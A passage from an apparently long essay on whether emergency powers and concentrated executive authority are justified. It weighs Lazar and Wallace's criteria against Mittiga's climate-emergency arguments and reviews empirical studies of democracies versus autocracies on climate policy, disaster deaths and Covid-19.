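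Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, describe how accountability continues once an emergency begins. Formally, legislatures must normally consent to emergency powers, and courts oversee their use. Informally, the government has to give reasons, the public approves or condemns them, and voters eventually decide. Deliberation still happens, but the order changes to "Act first, then deliberate to ratify and review."

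American practice gives some support to this account. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the National Emergencies Act as a framework Congress established to both facilitate and constrain executive action. In *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, which Lawfare also covered, a group of Republican-led states went to court to try to force the Biden administration to keep using an emergency public health power that restricts travel into the United States. The administration wanted to stop using it, but the states could challenge that decision, so the president was not the only one with a say.

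Accountability of this kind needs a legislature, courts and voters who are still able and willing to act. In Hungary in 2020, only the prime minister's own party had the votes to withdraw the government's powers. Lazar concedes that a cunning and charismatic leader can subvert even the best emergency institutions. She replies that going without emergency powers has proved no safer, so critics should say which arrangement would be less dangerous. This is reasonable advice for people who write constitutions, but it is less reassuring to citizens whose constitution has already failed to restrain a leader.

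### Urgent and dangerous, sudden and temporary

Climate change is hard to fit into any definition of an emergency because the danger is enormous but develops slowly. Lazar and Wallace say that emergency powers are justified only when they are strictly necessary. The situation must be urgent and dangerous, so that the government has to respond. It must also be sudden and temporary, so that normal legislation is impossible or inappropriate. Finally, the special powers must have a reasonable chance of working.

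Lazar and Wallace separate an emergency from a crisis, which they treat as a matter of rhetoric. Anyone can call something a crisis by naming a threat to important values and a point of no return. An emergency begins only when the proper authority makes a formal decision that meets legal criteria. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract. A crisis that is not an emergency may still be more serious than an emergency.

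Lazar and Wallace describe climate change as urgent and dangerous but neither sudden nor temporary. "There is time to make laws", they write, so people who want to govern the climate by emergency decree must believe that democracies are unwilling rather than unable to act. Lazar and Wallace call this "at heart a refusal of democracy". A forest fire or flood made worse by climate change can still be an emergency in the full legal sense.

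The case for requiring an emergency to be "temporary" is weaker than the case for requiring it to be "sudden". In her book, Lazar wrote that something can stay urgent for a long time, as cancer does until it is cured or in remission. She added that a government facing a longer threat has more opportunity to pass well-considered laws, so time limits on emergency powers make sense. That opportunity explains better than the word "temporary" why a lasting danger should go back to the legislature. An epidemic may last for three years, but a government may need to rule by decree only for the first few weeks.

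Requiring an emergency to be sudden also causes a problem, because a legislature can waste the time it has. Suppose it ignores a slow danger for thirty years, and its successors discover that they have a month left before the harm becomes irreversible. It would be perverse to deny them emergency powers just because the danger developed slowly. However, a government that caused the shortage of time by waiting has a poor claim to those powers, and granting them regardless of how the time ran out would reward delay.

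### Mittiga's asteroid

Mittiga calls the requirement that an emergency be sudden and brief ad hoc, and suspects that its purpose is to exclude climate change. As a counterexample, he imagines that scientists discover an asteroid that is highly likely to hit the Earth by the end of this century. The impact would probably be catastrophic and might end civilisation and most life on the planet. Countries could avert or greatly reduce the harm, but only through sweeping joint action that starts immediately and continues for several decades. Although this danger is not sudden and the measures against it would not be temporary, Mittiga thinks it is an emergency that could make special legal powers legitimate.

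The asteroid example shows that urgency depends on the last date on which a decision can still work, not on the date of impact, which may be decades later. Mittiga rightly points out that it is a mistake to relax about a danger because it is seventy years away.

To conclude that a government should suspend procedure now, we also need to compare the time left for a decision with the time a decision takes. Mittiga stipulates that work on the asteroid must begin immediately, but in a programme lasting several decades, "immediately" probably leaves room for a few months of legislation. Governing by decree would save only the difference in time between a decree and a fast statute. If those months made success slightly less likely, that would be a real loss, and we could weigh it against the risk of entrenchment using the break-even rule. But the reduction in the chance of success would be much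 smaller than the chance that the asteroid destroys civilisation.

Decrees would also be a poor way to respond to the asteroid. The work would have to continue through many changes of government, and a president's order generally lasts only until another president revokes it. Because the action has to be multilateral, one country's emergency powers would not be enough. Lazar and Wallace make this point about climate change, arguing that no single state could call authoritarian climate government necessary unless all states, or at least the key ones, adopted it too.

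The asteroid example would support suspension if astronomers found only one workable launch date for a deflecting spacecraft, and it was ten days away. The impact would still be seventy years off, but there would be no time to pass an ordinary bill. This looks like a true emergency arising from a slow danger. Lazar and Wallace could accept it if "sudden" described the deadline for deciding instead of the danger itself, and that change would improve their criteria. Some climate decisions might meet the revised test, but replacing a country's power stations, vehicles and heating systems would not, because that takes many years of work under many governments.

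If parliament debated the asteroid for a year and then refused the money, the vote might be foolish, but the problem would be parliament's refusal rather than a lack of time. Even then, Mittiga might not recommend a decree, because he has more hope for disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority.

### What climate emergency declarations do

Mittiga also objects that Lazar and Wallace never make clear who the "proper authority" is, and that they end up with "something like the inverse" of Schmitt's view, in which an emergency is whatever the proper authority designates as one. If so, they have to explain why so many authorities have declared a climate emergency. By late 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions in forty countries had done so, including eighteen national governments and the European Union.

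Comparing Lazar and Wallace with Schmitt is only partly fair, because they require an emergency declaration to meet a necessity test. An authority can therefore be wrong to declare an emergency, whereas no legal standard could show that Schmitt's sovereign was mistaken.

Climate emergency declarations spread quickly and then almost stopped. The Australian city of Darebin made the first in 2016, according to Quartz's *climate emergency declarations cover 14 percent of the world population*. More than 1,000 jurisdictions had followed by October 2019, according to *Climate Emergency and Cities*, and Quartz reported at least 2,248 by 2022. The campaign group Climate Emergency Declaration's count for late 2024 is only two higher. Local councils in Britain and Canada account for more than half of the group's total.

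Most of these declarations change nobody's legal powers. The British parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019 by passing an opposition motion with "no direct consequences for policy", according to the World Economic Forum's *The UK has declared a state of emergency on climate change* (2019). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the declaration does not bind the government. Canada's House of Commons passed a non-binding resolution the following month, and the government approved an oil pipeline the next day. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021) at New York University uses the Canadian case to argue that declarations can give politicians cover. It also observes that leaders who make them do not invoke the legal procedures they use in wars and natural disasters.

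A local council's declaration of a climate emergency may have some indirect effect. *The Potential Legal Effect of Declarations of Climate Emergency*, a briefing from the London barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building, says that such a declaration will generally lack "legal teeth" and that much depends on how it is drafted. One court left open whether a declaration could be relevant when judges review a grant of planning permission. The Climate Mobilization, which campaigns for declarations, says that councils have gone on to monitor their progress, adopt new regulatory tools and seek new legal powers.

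Unlike a symbolic declaration, a formal declaration by an American president would unlock statutory powers. The law professor Mark Nevitt, whom Lazar and Wallace quote, wants to use emergency powers against climate change in this way. But most of the 2,364 declarations came from bodies with no such powers. Those by the eighteen national governments are harder to dismiss, because national governments have the strongest claim to be proper authorities. They declared that the danger is grave and urgent, which Lazar and Wallace accept. But a symbolic declaration doesn't address whether a legislature has time to act, so it can't count as a finding that ordinary law would come too late.

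Lazar and Wallace think it is harmful to use the word "emergency" both for declarations that allow a government to detain people and seize property and for declarations meant to draw attention to a serious issue. People who hear the word constantly may take less notice when a fire approaches. Some citizens already resist wildfire evacuation orders, which they regard as abuses of state power. The worry is plausible, but Lazar and Wallace don't show that climate declarations made anyone more likely to stay behind, so their claim that emergency talk has "deadly consequences" goes further than their evidence.

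### Slate's paradox

Asteroids and global warming raise a problem that earlier writers on emergency mostly did not face, because they had visible dangers in mind. Daniel Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that older theories justify drastic measures by an actual, present threat. They also rely on people agreeing afterward that breaking the rules was worth it. If a government acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster completely, nobody observes the emergency that would have justified its actions, and by the older theories it had no right to act.

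The paradox is awkward for Lazar as well as for defenders of suspension. Her answer to Schmitt depends on letting the government act and having institutions examine its reasons later. If the disaster never comes, those institutions will find it hard to tell good judgement from a false alarm.

When a government takes emergency measures and no disaster follows, its citizens learn little about whether the danger was real. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 governments each face a forecast of disaster, and 100 of the forecasts are right. All 1,000 governments take emergency measures, which prevent 80 of the 100 real disasters. Afterwards 980 countries are safe, but 900 of them were never in danger. For a citizen of a safe country, the chance that the danger was real has fallen only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, so the country's safety hardly refutes the forecast or vindicates the government.

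When a country takes emergency measures and stays safe, what people conclude about the danger depends on how well they already thought the measures worked. Suppose 1,000 countries take such measures after forecasts of disaster, and 100 of them are in real danger. If the measures never fail, all 1,000 stay safe, so a country's safety is no evidence of whether its forecast was right. If the measures are useless, only the 900 that were never in danger stay safe. A supporter with complete faith in the government can therefore keep believing the forecast, while a critic who thinks the measures did nothing will conclude that there was no danger, and both are reasoning correctly from their assumptions. A disaster that left survivors would show that the danger was real, but supporters could still say that the powers came too late or were too weak.

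Slate looks for a legitimate way to act on foresight in the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, which discusses how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A more ordinary legal approach is to judge the government's decision by what it had reason to believe at the time, as courts do with people who claim self-defence. Because the government could otherwise revise its forecast afterwards to justify the decision, it would have to publish the forecast before acting, along with the evidence and preferably some earlier predictions that outsiders could check.

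The paradox is also weaker where scientists understand the danger well, because people can then observe more than the absence of a disaster. If a spacecraft deflected Mittiga's asteroid, astronomers could measure the new orbit and calculate that the old one would have ended in a collision. In an epidemic, researchers can compare places that acted early with places that acted late, although the places will differ in other ways too.

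### Four dangers compared

Whether time is really short, and whether anyone else can verify it, varies greatly between the dangers for which people invoke emergency.

| Danger | Time for a decision | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Minutes | Sensors detect it, with some risk of false alarm | None after impact |
| Spreading virus | Days to weeks | Tests detect it, after a delay | Governments can slow the spread, but deaths are permanent |
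| Warming over decades | Years, with some earlier deadlines | Instruments record it | Some losses, such as extinctions, are permanent |
| Forecast technology | Disputed | Little direct evidence before someone builds it | Possibly none after release |

The missile satisfies the time premise almost by definition, because no assembly could meet before it landed. States with nuclear weapons therefore decide in advance who may order a launch. The example also shows that we should ask whether the response is reversible, as well as whether the danger is. If the alarm is false, a government can apologise for sending people into shelters, but it can't call back a missile it fired in reply.

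Lazar uses an epidemic as her example of a threat that cannot wait for long debate in two chambers, and with a virus that premise holds for a while. Hungary's parliament spent ten days on its emergency bill in 2020, and infections that double every three days increase about tenfold in that time. Taiwan was already partly prepared. Noema's *The Long Shadow Of The Future* describes how its government activated a Central Epidemic Command Center before recording a single case, and had banned all Chinese visitors by 6 February 2020. A government can lift a travel ban as soon as it proves unnecessary, so acting early on weak evidence is easier to defend here than with the missile. After some weeks, the legislature has had time to decide for itself which measures should continue.

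Warming is visible and slow, so the argument for suspension has to rest mainly on irreversibility. Lazar and Wallace reply that irreversibility is not special to warming, since traffic policy and military action also cause deaths that no one can undo. But a parliament can repeal a bad traffic law and stop further deaths, but it cannot bring back an extinct species. Irreversibility is a good reason to act before the loss occurs. Whether it is also a reason to bypass the legislature depends, as with the asteroid, on how soon a decision must be made to prevent the loss.

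A forecast technology is the hardest of the four cases, and advanced AI is the obvious example. Experts disagree widely about when AI might become catastrophically dangerous, and failures of today's systems are uncertain evidence about much more capable ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the risks of the most advanced AI as unobserved and often unanticipated, and criticise inferring future risks only from past ones. A legislature that insisted on seeing the danger first might act too late. But a leader who asked for emergency powers would be relying on a forecast that few people could check, and Slate's paradox would make the result almost as hard to check afterwards. People who don't know how long they have should start legislating at once, but they can't yet say that legislation would come too late.

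## Whether democracies act too slowly on climate change

For more than fifty years, some environmental writers have argued that democracies cannot or will not protect the environment in time. Climate change is therefore the subject on which researchers have most thoroughly tested whether democracies fail to meet urgent threats, by comparing them with autocracies. Most of these researchers, however, measured how much governments did, not how quickly.

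### From Hardin to Gilley

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) that people who share a resource will ruin it if each of them is free to take more. His main concern was population growth, and one of the essay's subheadings was "Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable". Lazar and Wallace treat this as proof of Hardin's authoritarian leanings. But Hardin wanted any coercion to have the agreement of a majority of the people affected, which is how democracies pass most laws.

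In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that people would freely accept limits on population and industry, and thought that only authoritarian governments might be able to impose them. William Ophuls gave up on liberal democracy in the 1970s.

These writers worried mostly about scarcity, but later ones worried that climate change set a deadline for action. The scientist James Lovelock called for suspension in a 2010 interview, comparing climate change to a war and saying "It may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while". David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith had already proposed redesign in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), arguing for permanent government by trained experts, with Singapore as a partial model.

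The political scientists Mark Beeson and Bruce Gilley looked at what was already happening in Asia. Beeson argued in 2010 that environmental decline would make authoritarian responses more common there, and perhaps necessary. In a 2012 study of China's climate policy, Gilley described "authoritarian environmentalism", in which a few executive agencies hold the power, the public has little part in decisions, and the state restricts individual freedom. He found that this system was better at producing policies than results, which weakens the case for copying it.

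### Why democracies might be slow

Critics who think democracies act too slowly on climate change usually blame elections. International IDEA's *Climate Change and Democracy* summarises a 2009 argument by David Held and Angus Fane-Hervey, who put short-termism first among four features of liberal democracies that obstruct climate policy. Parties seek re-election every few years, so they attend to what voters want now. A carbon tax raises fuel prices before the next election, while most of its benefits arrive decades later and in other countries.

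Many of the people who would benefit from climate action are not yet born, so they cannot vote. This is a serious problem for democracy, but they would have no vote in a dictatorship either. A dictator who expects to rule for thirty years may plan further ahead than a prime minister, but one who fears a coup next month may not plan at all.

Democracies also have many veto points, where an actor such as a second chamber, a court or a coalition partner can block a measure. These should make climate laws harder to pass, but also harder to repeal. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between* (2022) tested whether political constraints hold back changes in environmental policy and found limited evidence that they do.

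Organised fossil-fuel interests are probably a bigger obstacle. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger, whom Lazar and Wallace cite, argues that polluters have "double representation", through industry on the right and labour unions on the left. *Political Economy of Climate Change Policy*, a working paper from Oxford's Smith School, reports that countries whose economies depend heavily on carbon-intensive industry adopt less climate policy. But Lazar and Wallace warn against blaming a small elite for everything. Ordinary people own houses, cars and pensions whose value depends on cheap energy, and many fear losing out.

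Businesses can also push for climate policy. *Industrial interests in comparative climate politics* covers 74 countries from 2000 to 2018 and uses exports of low-carbon technology to measure the strength of green industry. Countries with stronger green industries adopted more climate policies, but only if they were democracies. Democracies seem to be open to lobbying by solar companies as well as coal companies.

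An autocrat can ignore many of these pressures. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, attributes China's dominance in renewable energy and electric vehicles to its leaders' far-sightedness (CleanTechnica, 2025). But the advantage depends on what the leaders want. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (Shen, 2024) reports that China's leadership took environmental protection seriously only after 2012. Before then, local officials sometimes sacrificed it to goals that mattered more for their promotion. An autocrat can impose a climate policy quickly, but can also delay one for decades without being voted out.

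### Policies and emissions

Studies comparing democracies with other regimes reach different results depending on whether they measure policies or emissions. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that democracies showed more political commitment to limiting climate change, but they found no equally clear effect on emissions. Later writers have called this a gap between words and deeds.

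Lindvall and Karlsson (2024), in *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus*, reviewed 72 articles and book chapters from more than two decades of research. They concluded that democracies tend to adopt better climate policies, laws and regulations, but that the evidence linking democracy to falls in carbon dioxide emissions is weak. Economic growth, income distribution, the energy mix and corruption all mattered significantly more. None of the studies gave evidence that autocracies do better.

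Even when democracies emit less, democracy may not be the reason. Long-established democracies differ from autocracies in wealth, climate, industry and much else. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same country as it becomes more democratic. *Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* does this and reports that democracies have lower emissions than other countries, but that becoming a democracy does not lower a country's emissions in the same way. Democratic institutions may need a long time to have an effect, or something else may explain most of the difference between countries.

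Some of the difference comes from trade. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel, its own emissions fall while those of the exporting country rise. *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* (Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger, 2025) examined 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 and found that democracies move more of their pollution abroad. Countries that offshored a lot had lower emissions at home than countries that offshored little, and the gap was about a tonne per person larger among the more democratic countries. Moving emissions abroad does not reduce the global total, so studies that count only emissions within a country's borders make democracies look better than they are.

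### Corruption, income and oil

A law against deforestation does little good if loggers can bribe the inspectors. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, Povitkina (2018) tested whether corruption cancels the benefits of democracy, using data on carbon dioxide emissions per person in 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. She scored each country from 0 to 10 on both democracy and freedom from corruption, and allowed for income, exports, oil production and several other factors.

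The study found that more democratic countries emitted less only if they scored above about 6 for freedom from corruption, roughly Slovakia's level. About 35 per cent of the sample scored that high. The estimates imply that among countries scoring 9, each extra point of democracy goes with emissions about 14 per cent lower. Among the more corrupt countries, there was no significant difference between democracies and autocracies. Low corruption did not go with lower emissions in autocracies, and Saudi Arabia did no better than the far more corrupt Yemen.

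Povitkina illustrates the mechanism with Brazil and Germany. Both adopted climate policies, but Brazilian officials took bribes to permit illegal logging, while German regulators enforced their standards and emissions fell by 27 per cent between 1990 and 2015. Part of Germany's fall came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification, so the comparison somewhat overstates the contrast. The broader finding about corruption is still well supported. *The Impact of Corruption on Climate Change Mitigation* (Sundström, Harring and colleagues, 2024) reviews 200 studies and concludes that corruption increases emissions and damages forests and other carbon sinks.

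Income also seems to matter. Barbier (2024), in *Greenness and Democracy*, measured each country's experience of electoral democracy over forty years, giving more weight to recent years, and compared it with green policies between 1995 and 2020. More democratic experience went with stricter climate policy only in countries where income per person exceeded about $17,000, roughly the level of the Dominican Republic. The threshold was about $8,000, close to Bolivia's income, for the green share of government stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis and during Covid-19. The data on strictness covered only 49 economies, none of them poor, so the exact $17,000 threshold deserves little trust. But Islam, in *How Reliable Is the Democracy-Climate Nexus?*, used six measures of democracy and also found that its link with lower emissions was much weaker in low-income countries.

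Autocracies vary at least as much as democracies do. Kakenmaster (2024), in *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared 108 countries under authoritarian rule between 1990 and 2021. Dictators can use oil and gas money to pay soldiers, buy off rivals and fund welfare, so they have a strong reason to protect that income. Kakenmaster expected them to be less free to do this where a legislature or another body could investigate them.

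The data fit that expectation. In autocracies with very weak constraints on the executive, an extra $1,000 of oil and gas income per person was associated with about 0.48 tonnes of additional emissions per person, compared with about 0.13 tonnes where constraints were strong. Emissions from extracting oil and gas may explain part of the link with income, but they don't obviously explain why the link is weaker where constraints are strong.

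Oversight can have this effect even when no one intends to help the climate. In 2009, members of Kuwait's National Assembly voted to cancel contracts worth billions of dollars for expanding oil refining, which delayed the expansion. They accused the emir and the oil minister of misusing funds and avoiding the normal tender process. Kakenmaster's results don't show what would happen if a democracy weakened its own legislature, but they are evidence against the idea that an executive with fewer constraints will generally use its freedom to cut emissions.

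Shen accepts that autocracies can make policy faster if their leaders care about the climate, but they have more trouble enforcing it. A democratic government learns about violations from journalists, campaigners and residents, whereas an autocratic one has frightened many of these people into silence and must send inspectors. The first wave of China's central environmental inspections penalised 29,000 enterprises and led to the detention of 1,527 people. Shen thinks these campaigns have worked against ordinary pollution and could work for carbon. But when China started a national carbon market in 2021, unreliable data hampered it, and some of the firms that local governments had hired to check companies' emissions knowingly helped to falsify the figures.

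### Lazar and Wallace against Mittiga

Lazar and Wallace say that democracies "actually perform better than authoritarian regimes" on climate change. They point out that Mittiga's 2022 article cites four works showing this. One of the four, by Povitkina, supports the claim only for countries with little corruption. Mittiga replies that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for any type of regime, and that corruption and economic development seem to matter more. He also denies ever claiming that autocracies do better.

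Lindvall and Karlsson reviewed 72 pieces of research, so Mittiga was wrong to call the evidence scant. Most of it favours democracies when the measure is laws and regulations, which supports Lazar and Wallace. On emissions, Mittiga is closer to the truth. In *Democracy and the Environment*, Baragwanath and Gulzar (2026) surveyed the research again, added new data and found at best a weakly positive correlation between democracy and environmental outcomes. They argue that "democracy" is too coarse a category, and that outcomes depend on whether particular institutions give leaders good information and a reason to think long-term. Such institutions can exist in an autocracy, and Baragwanath and Gulzar give China as an example of targeted improvement.

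Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues take a similar position in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), a response to Lazar and Wallace. They agree that authoritarianism is not the answer but don't think regime type is the main constraint, because fossil-fuel interests can capture both democratic and authoritarian governments. Some parts of democracy seem to matter more than others. *The diverse impacts of democracy on greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), which covers more than 150 countries over three decades, links direct popular voting and civil society participation to lower emissions more strongly than it does judicial constraints on the executive. If that is right, a government that silenced voters and campaigners would remove the parts of democracy that help the climate most, while one that weakened its courts might do the climate little harm.

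Averages across countries are still a poor guide to the effects of suspending democratic procedures, because they compare different countries, while suspension would make an existing democracy less democratic. *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?* (Bernauer and Böhmelt, 2025) offers a closer test. It looked at 160 countries between 1991 and 2022 and identified those whose score for electoral democracy fell by at least a tenth of the scale. It found no significant change in either the number of climate policies or emissions when this happened, although many people presume that climate policy suffers.

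Bernauer and Böhmelt tested whether loosening democratic constraints harms climate policy, but their result also counts against the idea that it helps. If those constraints were holding climate policy back, loosening them might have produced some visible improvement. The result calls for caution, because the leaders in these cases rarely took power for the sake of the climate, and a climate-minded government might have used that power differently. The estimate for policies was also imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 6 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more, and the study counted policies that governments adopted but not those they dismantled.

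Lazar and Wallace compare regimes with each other, while Mittiga also compares them with what the problem requires. Annual global emissions have grown by more than 50 per cent since countries signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and Mittiga asks where any democracy has acted at the necessary speed and scale. Bernauer and Böhmelt, who think democracies do better on average, agree that almost none is doing enough to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The failure premise therefore looks fairly strong for climate change, but the efficacy premise does not, because nobody has shown that concentrated power would have cut emissions faster.

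### Laws passed in days

Democratic legislatures can move fast when they want to. On 9 March 1933, during a banking panic, the US Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices plunged the same day, and a revised version became law on 3 October. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons in April 2019, less than four weeks after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. In March 2020 both chambers of the German parliament approved about €156 billion of new borrowing to deal with Covid-19, within a week of the cabinet's proposal.

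Mittiga doubts that democracies have handled many emergencies without using "authoritarian" emergency powers, and the banking panic partly supports him. Roosevelt closed the banks by proclamation three days before Congress met, and Congress then approved the closure and extended his powers. But the 2008 rescue and New Zealand's gun law were ordinary statutes, and neither government had to set aside elections, courts or free speech to pass them.

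All these legislatures were responding to an event that everyone could see, and their members expected to suffer politically within days or weeks if they did nothing. When the House voted no, the consequences were visible that afternoon. The measures were also easy to bear at first, because governments borrowed most of the money and New Zealand's law fell on a minority of gun owners, whom the state compensated. Climate policy seldom has any of these advantages. Voters notice no immediate harm when a legislature rejects a carbon tax, but motorists will complain within a month if it passes one.

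Democracies can change energy policy just as fast when the danger is visible. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany feared losing its main supply of gas. In May its parliament passed a law to speed up the approval of terminals for importing liquefied gas by ship, less than two weeks after the governing parties introduced it. The first terminal opened in December. The terminals import a fossil fuel, so they were not a gain for the climate, but they show that a democracy can cut years from the planning and construction of energy infrastructure by passing an ordinary law.

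Legislatures have passed climate laws quickly when the immediate cost was low. In June 2019 Britain adopted a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050, which imposed no immediate costs, about two weeks after the government put the change before parliament. The United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act, its largest climate law, in August 2022, less than three weeks after Senate Democrats announced a deal on it. They had failed for more than a year to agree on earlier versions, and the bill they settled on relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy instead of a carbon tax. In July 2025 a Republican Congress voted to end many of those subsidies early.

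These laws are exceptional, and a list of only the fastest laws would make any legislature look quick. But they do refute the claim that democratic procedure is inherently too slow. The American case also suggests that slow procedure was not the main obstacle. The deal took a year because a few senators objected to its cost, and the law lost much of its force three years later because voters had elected people who opposed it.

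## Whether concentrated power saves lives in disasters and pandemics

The case for concentrated power should be strongest in a sudden disaster. After an earthquake, a government may have to clear roads, requisition buildings and move people within hours, which leaves no time for a parliament to debate each order. Researchers can also count the deaths fairly soon, whereas a climate policy may take decades to show its effects. Disasters and pandemics therefore test the efficacy premise, the claim that concentrated power would do better than ordinary procedure, more directly than climate policy does.

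### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

In *Emergencies* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether fewer people die in natural disasters when the constitution gives the executive more emergency powers. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each covering one country in a year when it suffered a flood, earthquake, epidemic or similar event.

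Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six provisions. Three concern how easily the executive can obtain a state of emergency: who may declare one, who must consent, and which grounds justify it. The other three concern the powers the executive gains: whether it may dissolve parliament, whether it may suspend basic rights, and whether it may seize property and censor the media. They averaged each set of three into a separate index. They adjusted for the number of people affected, because large disasters kill more people than small ones under any constitution, and for population, income, form of government, region and several other factors.

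They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more powers. The index of powers had a coefficient of 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths, so a country whose constitution grants all the listed powers would lose about 2.2 times as many people in a comparable disaster as one whose constitution grants none. The margin of error is wide, from about 25 per cent more deaths to four times as many. How easily the executive could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

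The pattern held for every type of disaster. It was strongest for floods and other water-related disasters, with about 3.5 times as many deaths, and weakest for biological disasters, which include epidemics, with about 1.9 times as many. It became stronger when Bjørnskov and Voigt left out the mostly rich members of the OECD. Of the three kinds of power, only the power to suspend rights had a statistically significant link with deaths by itself. It was associated with about 68 per cent more deaths.

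Bjørnskov and Voigt call this result counterintuitive. They suggest that many governments use disasters as a pretext to pursue other aims, and they still consider this the most plausible explanation in a 2024 book chapter, *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*. They point out that after larger disasters, regulation and government spending grew more in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more powers. They add that greater executive discretion may also hinder private relief.

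This is weak support for the pretext explanation, because a government that sincerely wanted to help would also spend more after a disaster and might well tighten its building rules. Bjørnskov and Voigt also say that governments with more emergency powers violated people's physical security more during serious disasters, but the relevant estimate in their table is close to zero.

The main result also may not reflect cause and effect, because countries don't adopt constitutions at random, even though disasters strike more or less at random. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether disaster-prone countries tend to have more permissive emergency provisions, and found that they don't. But a country with a history of coups or a badly run civil service might be more likely both to grant its executive sweeping powers and to bungle a rescue. Adjusting for income and form of government accounts for only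 part of such differences between countries.

Governments had declared a state of emergency in 23 per cent of the observations, and the link between powers and deaths was much the same whether or not they had. If using the powers caused the extra deaths, we would expect those deaths to occur mainly where governments had activated them. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that a government can act as if in an emergency without declaring one. They also note that their estimates of the effect of declaring an emergency are imprecise, perhaps because some governments use the powers well while others abuse them.

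The study is only modest evidence that emergency powers increase deaths. It is a bigger problem for the view that they save many lives, because anyone who holds that view has to explain why the countries with the most generous emergency provisions do worse. Perhaps these countries have weak states and would have done even worse without the powers, but nobody has shown this. Every country in the sample had some emergency provisions, so the study provides no evidence of how a government would manage with none.

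### Who ordered the lockdowns

Covid-19 struck nearly every country at about the same time, which made countries easier to compare. Italy declared a state of emergency on 31 January 2020. In *This time is different?* (2021), their study of the first wave, Bjørnskov and Voigt count 99 governments that had done so by 10 May, almost exactly half of the world's total. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* puts the number for the whole pandemic at 125 or more.

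Governments were much more likely to declare an emergency if their constitution would give them large extra powers, in democracies as well as autocracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers". Their estimates also show that declarations became more likely as the number of infections rose, so they go too far in concluding that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

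Whether a government declared an emergency is a poor measure of how far it concentrated power, because some governments ruled by decree without declaring one. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees with no state of emergency in force. India's government imposed a harsh national lockdown by executive order, without parliament's involvement.

Some countries relied on statutes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taiwan, which had few deaths in the first two years, never declared a constitutional emergency and instead used its communicable disease law and a special act that its legislature passed in February 2020. *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021) found no clear relationship between how democratic a country was and whether it relied on a constitutional state of emergency, a statute or some more doubtful legal basis.

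If a lockdown slows an epidemic, this shows that people should stay at home for a while, but not that one person should be able to order them to. The efficacy premise requires that the same restrictions work better, or start usefully sooner, when the executive can impose them without a legislature's consent.

Concentrating power sometimes saves very little time. Denmark's parliament had only 12 hours to review changes to the country's epidemic law in March 2020, while Britain's took four days to pass the Coronavirus Act. If infections double every three days, a 12-hour delay increases them by about 12 per cent, and a four-day delay multiplies them by about two and a half. Waiting four days would have done serious harm, but Britain did not have to wait for the new act. Ministers ordered the lockdown under a 1984 public health law, although lawyers disagreed about whether that law gave them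 the power to do so.

As the British case shows, restrictions passed by legislatures are often hard to separate from rule by decree, because many legislatures authorised ministers to write the detailed rules. For the argument, it matters whether the legislature set limits and could withdraw its permission, and whether courts could review the orders. Ginsburg and Versteeg's *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* found a good deal of such oversight across more than a hundred countries in the first months of the pandemic. New Zealand's High Court, for instance, later ruled that the first nine days of the stay-at-home order had lacked a legal basis, though it thought the restrictions were justified. Bjørnskov and Voigt are less impressed by this record, since dozens of lawsuits also show how often executives tried to exceed their powers.

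Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) measured deaths, which Ginsburg and Versteeg did not. Their paper, *Pandemic backsliding*, uses data on 144 countries from March to December 2020. Working with V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, they scored governments on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards: discrimination, breaches of rights that no emergency can justify suspending, violent enforcement, measures without a time limit, severe limits on the legislature, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Hungary's vaguely worded decree powers counted as a violation.

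Only 14 countries committed no violations. The overall violation score, from 0 to 1, had no statistically significant relationship with reported Covid-19 deaths after adjusting for the population's age and health, health spending, previous deaths and the level of democracy before the pandemic. Edgell and colleagues also found little sign that high death rates had driven governments to commit more violations.

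A result like this does not rule out a moderate effect. For a country with the average score of about 0.2, the estimates are consistent with anything from about 26 per cent fewer deaths in a given quarter to 17 per cent more than in a country that committed no violations. They are evidence against any claim that violations of democratic standards greatly reduced deaths, but a government could still argue that its own violations had helped a little.

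Violent enforcement was associated with more deaths. Edgell and colleagues suggest that police brutality might provoke people into breaking the rules, but they acknowledge that governments may turn to violence where people are already breaking them.

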